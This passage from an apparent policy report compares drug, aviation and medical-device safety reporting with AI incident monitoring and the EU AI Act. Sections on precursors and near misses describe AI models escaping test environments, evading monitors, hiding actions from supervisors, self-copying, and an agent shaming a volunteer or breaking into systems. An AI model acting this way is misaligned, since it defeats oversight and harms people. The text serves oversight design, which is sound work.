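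Drug developers face a small version of this problem when they first give a drug to humans. In London in 2006, six healthy men received an experimental antibody, TGN1412, within minutes of one another, and all suffered organ failure. European regulators then advised developers of risky drugs to treat one volunteer first and wait before treating others. A limit on exposure would have spared most of the six men, whereas better reporting would not have helped them. An AI provider can similarly release a model to a few users first, or release it without internet access. This works only if the harm stays within the first group, as a drug reaction does, rather than spreading like an epidemic.

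The objection is therefore correct for irreversible harms. Testing and limits on access have to come first, even though a model may behave differently in tests than in use.

### Users who hide what they do

Someone who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails won't report it. Victims may go to the police, but they rarely know that AI was involved. Regulators have the same difficulty with people who misuse or sell prescription opioids, so they also look at overdose deaths, calls to poison centres and police seizures. Police and security companies hold comparable records of fraud and hacking.

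Usage logs can also expose misuse, as when Anthropic used Clio to find a coordinated scheme across many accounts. But a careful user can divide a task among several providers, or avoid them all by running a downloaded model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No provider has logs of such a model or can recall the copies. Matias and Zhang want incident reporting that does not depend on developers. This would help people respond to attacks, but a developer can withhold a dangerous model only before publishing it.

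### Harms that appear years later

Doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, from 1938 to 1971 to prevent miscarriages and premature births. An estimated two to four million pregnant women took it or a similar drug, according to *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*. About one in 750 daughters exposed in the womb developed clear cell adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the vagina or cervix, usually between the ages of 15 and 31, so a trial that followed the mothers only until they gave birth would have found none of these cancers.

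*Vaginal Adenocarcinoma* reports that one Boston hospital treated seven patients aged 15 to 22 for this cancer between 1966 and 1969. The cluster was startling because vaginal cancer mostly affects women over 50. Arthur Herbst and his colleagues compared these patients and one from another hospital with 32 women of similar age who did not have the cancer. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken the drug DES while pregnant with them, and none of the comparison women's mothers had. Herbst published the result in 1971, and American doctors stopped using the drug in pregnancy.

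Herbst was lucky that the cancer was almost unknown in young women, that several patients came to the same hospital, and that he could still find out what their mothers had taken. DES also slightly raises the daughters' risk of breast cancer, according to *Cancer of the vagina* (2021), but that disease is so common that seven cases would not have alerted anyone.

Suppose children who rely on companion chatbots at age eight have more trouble keeping friends at 20. Their difficulties would look ordinary, as did the heart attacks that rofecoxib caused. Researchers could check for a link only if someone had recorded which children used which product and for how long. Parents may not remember, and providers may have deleted the logs. A provider could prepare by asking a sample of families for permission to keep a short record of use, without the conversations, and to contact them years later.

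### Harms spread over a whole society

AI might slightly reduce the variety of what people read, or make false claims a little more common. People who never use a chatbot would be affected too, because they read the same websites and vote in the same elections, so there would be no unexposed group to compare with users.

Antibiotic resistance is a close parallel. A person who has never taken an antibiotic can catch a resistant infection that other people's antibiotic use helped create, and a report about that person's own medicines would not show this. Laboratories detect the trend by testing samples of bacteria year after year. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that AI developers should protect the "information commons", the shared body of evidence that AI systems draw on and add to. In the same way that laboratories test bacteria, researchers could repeatedly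 check samples of news sites, reference works and scientific papers for errors instead of questioning users.

Such samples would show a change but not its cause. Introducing a product gradually gives better evidence about causes. If half of a region's schools adopt an AI tutor a year before the others, researchers can compare the two groups' results during that year. Once every school has the tutor, this comparison is no longer possible, so someone has to plan it before the product arrives.

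Slow harm can also build up inside an organisation. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) warns that as AI agents prove useful, people review their work less critically and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Each approval looks normal in the logs. A deployer could test for this by occasionally inserting a known error and counting how many reviewers catch it.

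### A product with no approved use

Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, called its indications, so doctors know when they are prescribing it for something else. A general-purpose model has no indications, so if a user asks a chatbot for an insulin dose and gets a wrong answer, the provider and the user can disagree about whether this was misuse or a failure.

The missing indication is less of a problem for detecting harms than for deciding what to do about them, since drug regulators accept reports about unapproved uses too. Because advisers knew what the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was for, they could weigh its clots against the hospital admissions it prevented. Nobody can make a single comparison like that for a model that writes software, comforts lonely people and answers medical questions. Weighing harms against benefits is easier for one use at a time, so providers and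 deployers should record the purpose in each report and judge the main uses separately.

### Models that never reach the market

A model that only its developer uses produces no reports from customers. Developers often have models stronger than the ones they sell, and may run these stronger models with fewer safeguards. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) raised this problem after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

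Drug regulation also requires companies to report harms during trials, long before approval and separately from market surveillance. In the United States, a company running a trial must report an unexpected and serious suspected reaction to the FDA within 15 days, or within seven if it was fatal or life-threatening. An equivalent rule for AI would cover training, testing and internal use.

Laws in California, New York and Illinois only partly cover incidents that have not yet caused harm. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer often can't establish that before investigating, and Arnold and Llerena argue that reports should supply such information instead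 of requiring it in advance. For less urgent events, they suggest periodic reports that would not have to wait for a product launch.

### Near misses and the aviation system

The main reply to these objections is to learn from events that stop short of harm. Commercial aviation has the best-known system for doing so, which grew out of a crash in 1974. On 1 December that year, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to tell TWA's, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

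The Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in April 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, and NASA, which runs the system, divide the work:

1. *Report.* A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an event to NASA. The reporter's name is on a detachable strip.
2. *Screen.* NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names included. It treats all other reports as confidential.
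3. *Remove names.* Staff may contact the reporter for details. They then stamp the strip with the date, return it and keep no copy, so NASA has no name to reveal.
4. *Warn.* NASA alerts whoever can correct the hazard and publishes some of the anonymous reports.

The returned strip also protects the reporter, which gives pilots a selfish reason to report their mistakes quickly. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine a pilot who reported the event within ten days or suspend the pilot's licence. This applies only if the violation was unintentional, did not involve a crime, an accident or incompetence, and was the pilot's first in five years.

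### How well near misses predict accidents

The system has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Its reports also contributed to a 1981 rule against distracting conversation in the cockpit at critical stages of a flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

TWA 514 can make near misses look more predictive than they are, because investigators picked out the earlier flight after the crash. A fair test would also count the many near misses that no crash followed. FlightGlobal reported 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near Washington's Reagan National Airport from October 2021 to December 2024, or about 13 a day. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided there, killing 67 people. The encounters showed that the airspace was dangerous, though nobody could have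 used them to predict the date of the collision.

The collision happened even though the FAA already had the data. After an aeroplane had come within 200 feet of a helicopter, a working group recommended moving or closing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American crashes, concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the FAA had neither analysed the data sufficiently nor acted in time.

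*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examines how American airlines learn. The airlines improved after their own and competitors' accidents, but changed their procedures after near misses only when the danger was obvious, according to The Daily Universe's *byu study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016).

Minor events can also have different causes from disasters. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, but a high ratio does not show that preventing the small events prevents the large ones. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries, such as cuts and falls, but that rate was a poor indicator of the risk of an explosion like the one that killed 15 people there in 2005.

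### Precursors of a catastrophic AI harm

A useful precursor therefore has to be an event that could plausibly lead to the catastrophe, which excludes rude answers, however common they are. One workable definition is an event in which a safeguard against catastrophe failed and few others remained.

| Possible precursor | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| A model leaves its test environment or uses passwords that nobody gave it | The developer's security staff, or the owner of the system it enters |
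| A model hides its actions from the people supervising it | The developer or deployer, and sometimes a user |
| An agent copies itself or rents computing power without permission | Cloud companies |
| A user gets most of the way to a weapon before a filter intervenes | The provider |
| A critical safeguard turns out to have been off for a week | The developer's employees |

Counting the failures that get past every safeguard can show whether the safeguards fail together. Suppose a model gets out of its test environment in 1 run in 100, and the monitoring system misses 1 escape in 100. If the two safeguards fail independently, about ten escapes will go unnoticed in 100,000 runs. If a later audit finds 300, the two safeguards together are much weaker than they seemed, probably because a model able to escape is also good at avoiding the monitor.

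Outsiders can already see some precursors. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for evidence of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, and of related behaviour. They collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. One language model filtered these to 183,420, and another scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored at least 5. None was catastrophic. The only one to score 8 involved an agent that published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code.

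Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, nearly fivefold, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so growing discussion of the subject doesn't explain the whole increase. Greater use of agents might explain it, but the study had no figures for how much agents were used. Screenshots can also be fake, although the scoring penalised implausible ones.

Bollinger and colleagues rate such transcripts among the most practical sources, but note that many of the most revealing traces, such as internal logs, belong to companies. Outsiders can see even less when an agent runs entirely on its owner's machine. The methods Bollinger and colleagues propose have not been tested on a real loss of control because nobody has confirmed one.

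Employees will therefore often be the only people able to report a precursor. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that any employee could flag misbehaviour by a model (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if their managers decide against disclosure. This scheme resembles the aviation system but lacks an independent operator. Shortly before the announcement, outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant wiki, and the company had not disclosed the posts (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

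GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends compulsory reporting of near misses, including those in training and internal use. It also recommends independent investigation of serious near misses and trial protections for companies that report early. Employees have more to fear from their employer than from regulators, so they would also need a confidential way to report to an outside body, as pilots have.

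Even a well-run scheme for reporting near misses would have two weaknesses that aviation does not share. First, a scheming model might hide its conduct, whereas pilots don't try to hide a near collision from radar. The reports would therefore mostly describe models that hid their conduct badly. Second, aviation can check its judgement of which near misses matter against actual crashes. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that aviation accepts some failures and invests heavily in learning from each, but nobody can make this check for a catastrophe that must never happen once. So although a precursor is a good reason to stop and investigate, the absence of precursors is a poor reason to think a model safe.

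The table sorts the main kinds of harm by what could reveal them. "Only testing" means that no other source could reliably give a warning in time, though testing may also fail.

| Kind of AI harm | Reports | Usage logs | Outside records | Only testing before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden and distinctive, such as a belief that the chatbot is a dead relative | Yes | Often | Can confirm the illness | No |
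| A small rise in a common illness, such as depression | Hardly | Weak signs | Yes, if linked to use | No |
| An agent deletes data or misdirects money | Yes | Yes | Yes, such as bank records | No |
| Fraud or hacking with a provider's model | From victims, who may not suspect AI | Sometimes | Yes, from police and security companies | No |
| The same with a downloaded model | From victims, who may not suspect AI | No | Yes, but nobody can recall the model | Yes, to prevent its release |
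| Delayed for years | Only if very distinctive | Show past use, if kept | Yes, but late | Rarely, because tests are too short |
| Spread thinly over a society | No | No | Perhaps, during a gradual introduction | No, because tests lack a society |
| Misbehaviour by an internal model | From employees | Yes, if the developer looks | Sometimes, from cloud companies or victims | No, but testing must precede internal use |
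| An irreversible catastrophe | Precursors only | Precursors only | Precursors only | Yes |

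## What medical-device rules require and how they have performed

Medical devices range from bandages to pacemakers and software that reads scans. Devices resemble AI more than drugs do, and regulators have already received hundreds of reports about devices that contain AI. Device rules are therefore the best available evidence of how legal duties to look for harm might work for AI.

### Why devices are closer to AI than drugs are

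Device makers often change a product after launch, whereas a drug's compound stays the same. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of FDA-authorised AI devices for radiology in which 44.9% had received software-version updates.

How well a device works also depends on how and where it is used. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who got a wrong blood-glucose reading because his test strips had expired. In another case, heart-scan software gave a patient a false all-clear because an analyst made a mistake. American rules count user error among the possible causes of a reportable event. A tool trained on one hospital's patients may also do worse on another's.

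European law treats software as a medical device only if the manufacturer specifically intends it for medical use, and excludes general-purpose software even when a hospital uses it. A general chatbot has no stated medical purpose, so it would normally fall outside the rules even if people ask it about their symptoms.

### What European law requires of manufacturers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Articles 83 to 92 cover surveillance:

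1. *Plan.* The manufacturer must actively collect and analyse data for the device's whole lifetime, following a written plan.
2. *Follow up clinically.* The manufacturer gathers clinical data from ordinary use, for example through a study, or explains why it doesn't need to.
3. *Summarise.* Above class I, the manufacturer writes a periodic safety update report. It revises the report at least once a year for classes IIb and III, and every two years for class IIa.
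4. *Report serious incidents.* The limit is 15 days, or ten for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in someone's health, and two for a serious threat to public health.
5. *Investigate and correct.* If the manufacturer recalls or modifies devices already in use, it must send users a notice that does not understate the risk. The law calls this a field safety corrective action.
6. *Report trends.* The manufacturer must also report certain increases in minor incidents.

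The European Commission and national authorities must search the combined reports for signals. The reports are meant to go into a shared database, EUDAMED. Four of its modules became compulsory on 28 May 2026, but the incident-reporting module was not one of them.

Three of the device requirements would be useful in rules for AI. First, the periodic report must include sales, an estimate of the number of users and, where practicable, how often they use the device. These figures make it possible to calculate incident rates, which incident reports alone do not allow, and an AI provider could take them from its logs. Second, a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway. Third, a manufacturer must tell the authorities before altering a device in a way that could affect later investigation. An equivalent rule would let an AI provider roll back a faulty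 model but not delete it.

### Setting a threshold for a trend

Under Article 88, manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of known side effects, or of incidents too minor to report individually, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and lead to unacceptable danger.

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible bleeding on head scans. The software sometimes marks a scan late, but a radiologist has already seen the bleeding and nobody is harmed. In its technical file, the company predicts two such incidents per 10,000 scans, so it expects ten in a month with 50,000 scans.

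If incidents occur independently at the predicted rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of 18 or more incidents is 1.4%, and the chance of 19 or more is 0.7%. A company that accepts at most a 1% risk of a false alarm each month would set its threshold at 19.

| Invented example | Scans | Expected incidents | Threshold | Actual incidents | Threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
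| January | 50,000 | 10 | 19 | 12 | No |
| February | 50,000 | 10 | 19 | 21 | Yes |
| March | 80,000 | 16 | 27 | 21 | No |

February and March have the same number of incidents, but March's rate is much closer to the prediction. The company should report the February increase, because a radiologist will not always notice the bleeding first.

At the usual 5% significance level, the threshold for 50,000 scans would fall to 16. But the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would then be about 45%, compared with 8% at a threshold of 19.

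Small, lasting increases are harder to detect. If the true rate rose by 40%, the count would reach 19 in only about 12% of months, which gives a 31% chance of detection within three months. Testing the three-month total instead, with a threshold of 44, would raise that chance to 40%, but the company wouldn't find a sudden failure until the end of the quarter. It could run both tests if it allowed for the extra false alarms.

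The main weakness of Article 88 is that the manufacturer chooses the predicted rate, the statistical method and the observation period. If this company had predicted four incidents per 10,000 scans, its threshold would have been 32 and February would have looked normal. Under official guidance from December 2025, surveillance plans should contain thresholds tied to the company's risk management, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-10*. An inspector should ask where the predicted rate came from and whether the company raised it after incidents became more common.

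### American reports, studies and identifiers

American device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The malfunction requirement covers some near misses. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

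The FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a device after launch, for example if its failure could seriously harm people or if it stays in the body for more than a year. In May 2011 it ordered 21 makers of metal-on-metal hip implants to conduct such studies. A similar power could be useful for AI, because a regulator could require a provider to compare users with non-users even if the provider would rather not.

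The United States and the EU require a unique device identifier, a code that shows the model and, for software, the version. If hospitals copy the code into incident reports, analysts can tell whether a fault began with an update.

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for changes to a device before making them. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will test them and how they could affect risk. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Updates outside the plan may need new validation, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*. This approach suits AI products that change every few months, provided someone compares the harms before and after each change.

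### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

Great Britain strengthened its device surveillance rules on 16 June 2025 to make incidents and trends easier to trace, according to *Medical devices*, a page from the British regulator, the MHRA. The EU may relax some of its own rules under the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules*, published on 16 December 2025.

Under the proposal, manufacturers of class IIb and III devices would update their safety reports after the first year and then every two years, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains. Manufacturers would have 30 days, up from 15, to report less critical serious incidents. They could also agree change control plans with notified bodies, which certify devices for the European market, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The European Parliament planned to vote on the reform in December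 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### Late and hidden reports

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined over 4.4 million first reports of adverse events that manufacturers sent to the FDA from September 2019 to December 2022. These included 13,587 reports about deaths and 1.55 million about injuries. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*, 13.6% arrived after the 30-day limit. Many others had missing or invalid dates, so nearly a third of all reports were either late or impossible to check against the deadline.

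Many of the late reports took more than 180 days to arrive. These made up 9.1% of all reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) attributes about half of the late reports to three manufacturers. A regulator could therefore reduce late reporting a lot by pursuing a few companies. Analysts who count reports by arrival date could also mistake one company clearing its backlog for a sudden rise in harm.

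From the late 1990s the FDA let makers of certain devices report well-known problems in periodic summaries. This arrangement, called alternative summary reporting, was meant to spare staff from reading thousands of near-identical reports, but the FDA kept the summaries in an internal database that the public could not see. In March 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the internal one held nearly 10,000 malfunctions. Surgeons who checked the public database would have thought the staplers far more reliable than they were. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old records.

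Summaries are still a sensible way to handle repeated faults, and an AI provider with 50,000 similar complaints would need them. The European rules allow them if the authorities agree on their content and frequency. The FDA now accepts public summaries of some malfunctions. But a public summary must state how many incidents it covers, and analysts must count the incidents rather than the summaries.

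Health professionals under-report device problems, as they do drug reactions. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* estimates that 45% of professionals had encountered an adverse event involving a device and 17% had reported one. Results varied widely between surveys.

### A hip implant that registries caught

DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, began selling the ASR hip implant in 2003. Its metal ball moved against a metal socket and shed particles that could damage the surrounding tissue. Patients then needed a second operation to replace the implant.

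A surgeon who replaces one failed hip implant has little reason to suspect the product, because implants fail for many reasons, including how the first surgeon positioned them. Australia's national joint registry, however, recorded the brand of every implant and every repeat operation, so its analysts could compare failure rates across brands. In 2007 they identified an unusually high rate for DePuy's ASR hip. DePuy stopped selling it in Australia in 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, after data from the registry for England and Wales showed that about one in eight patients had needed another operation within five years. By then about 93,000 people had received the implant.

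The registries did better than case reports because they recorded successes as well as failures. But registries that detect a problem depend on others to act on it, and the worldwide recall came three years after the Australian finding.

An equivalent for AI would record which organisations use a system, which version they run and what happens to everyone it affects. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging* encourages hospital departments to notify the college when they deploy a new AI device. Those notifications would give the college a list of users but not their patients' outcomes.

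### What reports reveal about AI devices

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports in the FDA's device database to AI devices that the agency had cleared between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a glucose meter that works with a smartphone, accounted for 594 of them (63%). (The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but its counts by product type contradict this.) The two products' high counts may reflect only wide use or diligent reporting by their makers.

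The reports were often incomplete. None gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date (compared with 22% for devices in general), and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional (compared with 43%). The event categories were also unreliable. Only two reports were classified as deaths, both among users of the glucose meter, and neither narrative gave a reason to blame the device. A remote patient-monitoring system had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

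Most AI devices have no adverse event reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events, involving only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those studied. The other devices may be safe or little used, or their users may not recognise mistakes. A tumour that software overlooks is harder to notice than a scanner that stops producing images, because the result looks like any other normal scan.

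### Recalls of AI devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for comparable devices in general. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

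*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, found a weaker link between recalls and missing clinical evidence. It examined 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. They had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other characteristics, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily.

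Ren and colleagues combined American adverse event reports with European safety notices to identify problems with how people used devices. These problems were linked to about three times the risk of recall, though the interval ran from 0.97 to 10.7. Part of any link between the notices and recalls is circular, because manufacturers issue the notices when they correct a device.

Of the 43 recalled devices in the same study, 22 appeared in neither the American reports nor the European notices. Some matches may have failed because product names differed, but someone watching only those two sources could still have missed half the recalled devices. Companies presumably found many of the faults through their own tests or customer complaints.

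The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, or about 15 months. Under the EU's proposed schedule, a manufacturer would update its safety report after one year and not again until the third. Many problems like these would appear between the two updates, so regulators would have to rely on incident and trend reports to learn of them.

Recall counts also miss some failures, because manufacturers can fix software without calling the fix a recall. Lee and colleagues did not count those fixes.

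### Errors that do not fit the form

Device report forms were designed for products such as stents and hip implants, which usually fail one at a time, but an AI device can fail without any single result being clearly wrong. Babic and colleagues imagine a tool that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the tool may still be working properly, since one in five patients given that score should be healthy. But if only 30 of 100 patients given that score have the disease, the tool is badly miscalibrated, and no individual patient's report could reveal it.

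A tool's performance can decline, or drift, because its patients, or the links between their characteristics and their illnesses, have changed since its training. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied software that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify high-risk patients. Using 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans, they found that a falling share of the patients it flagged were truly at high risk. Because the software had not broken down on any particular day, there was no single event to report.

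**Failure in a subgroup.** Suppose a skin-cancer tool is allowed to miss up to 10% of cancers. Among 1,000 patients with cancer, it misses 8% of the 900 with lighter skin and 25% of the 100 with darker skin. It misses 72 + 25 = 97 cancers in total, or 9.7%, so it meets the overall target despite missing a quarter of the cancers in patients with darker skin. Reports of those 25 cases would reveal the pattern only if they recorded skin colour and somebody knew how many patients in each group the tool had examined. Evidence from before launch rarely helps. Among 13 recalled AI devices with clinical studies, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found one study with information on subgroups by sex and two with information on subgroups by age.

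To find these errors, someone has to compare the tool's outputs with what later happened to a large group of patients. Babic and colleagues suggest quarterly reports in which manufacturers describe changes in training data and conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar results. The manufacturer would often need hospitals to supply the true diagnoses.

*AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology, treats the search for drift and for patient subgroups for which a device performs poorly as part of the general surveillance duty already in Article 83 of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR). But *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds no standard set of performance measures for such devices, so two manufacturers could both comply and still produce figures that can't be compared.

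Reviewing complete records can also reveal language models' errors. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study in 16 Kenyan clinics where a model advised health workers. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, and 67 of these reached the final notes. A later randomised trial measured outcomes for 9,691 patients and found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse events that investigators attributed to the model.

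### What the FDA has done about measuring AI in use

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, following up a discussion by its digital health advisers in November 2024. According to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the questions covered performance measures, data sources, the interaction between people and AI, and what should trigger a response. The request covered subjects that the incident form leaves out, but it placed no new duties on manufacturers.

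The FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions and relaxed its oversight of some products. Manufacturers of software that the FDA doesn't regulate as a device don't have to send it device reports. The agency does not appear to have turned the public's answers into requirements for monitoring drift or subgroups, so manufacturers and hospitals still largely decide what to measure.

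## What the EU AI Act requires, and how far drug and device methods would satisfy it

The European Union's 2024 AI Act takes much of its structure from EU product law, including the rules for medical devices. It sets one group of monitoring duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. So far only the duties for general-purpose models have practical effect. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules and loosened one part of the monitoring duty.

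### Article 72, paragraph by paragraph

Article 72 contains the duty of post-market monitoring. The European Commission's *Article 72* gives the amended text, which has four paragraphs:

1. *System.* The provider of a high-risk system must set up and document a way of monitoring it, in proportion to the technology and its risks.
2. *Data.* The provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance for the system's whole lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The duty does not extend to sensitive operational data held by police and other law-enforcement deployers.
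3. *Plan.* Monitoring must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission must adopt guidance on the plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027.
4. *Overlap.* Providers that already have a monitoring plan under certain other EU product laws, including device law, may add the AI elements to that plan if the protection is equivalent. Some financial institutions have the same choice.

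The third paragraph originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced the template with guidance, which a provider may depart from, though an inspector would probably ask why. The new deadline is only three months before the first high-risk rules apply, which leaves little time for a company that needs dozens of deployers to agree to share data.

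Article 72 requires providers to collect data "actively", so they can't just wait for complaints. But it doesn't specify how often to analyse the data, how to measure how much a system is used, or how large a change matters. One provider might compare outcomes across groups of users every week while another checks overall accuracy once a year, and both could argue that their monitoring was proportionate.

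### Which duties apply now

| Duty | Who has it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring plan (Article 72) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | In practice, probably the same dates |
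| Monitoring and alerts (Article 26(5)) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates |
| Serious-incident reports (Article 55(1)(c)) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

A provider of recruitment software probably has nothing to report under Article 73 before December 2027, even though the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also postponed the rules that define those systems.

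Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption quickly. But a provider could have a motive to describe its updates as minor.

### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The usual limit is 15 days after the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". The latter is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The provider may submit an incomplete report first.

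These limits are maximums. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, suspecting a link is enough, as it is for drugs. The definition of a serious incident weakens this duty because it covers only incidents that lead "directly or indirectly" to harm. A provider that hasn't investigated can argue that it knows only of a harm that coincided with the use of its product, and doesn't yet know of a serious incident.

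After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If they have reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must also stop using the system. A hospital or employer will often see the harm first, so the provider should include in the instructions a contact point and a list of the details it needs.

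### The unfinished guidance on serious incidents

The European Commission had to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It issued a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, according to its *AI Act* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one.

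The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines harm and cause fairly broadly. Serious harm to health includes a hospital stay and a psychological illness that disrupts daily life. An incident counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it, even if a person made the final decision, as when a doctor misses an illness because software classed the patient as low-risk.

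The draft excludes incidents that result from wrong or unexpected use, whereas EU device law counts a use error as an incident if the product's ergonomic design contributed to it. This difference matters for AI because the way a system presents its answers affects how much people trust them. For example, a provider could blame a recruiter for accepting a bad ranking of candidates when the screen gave no reason to doubt it.

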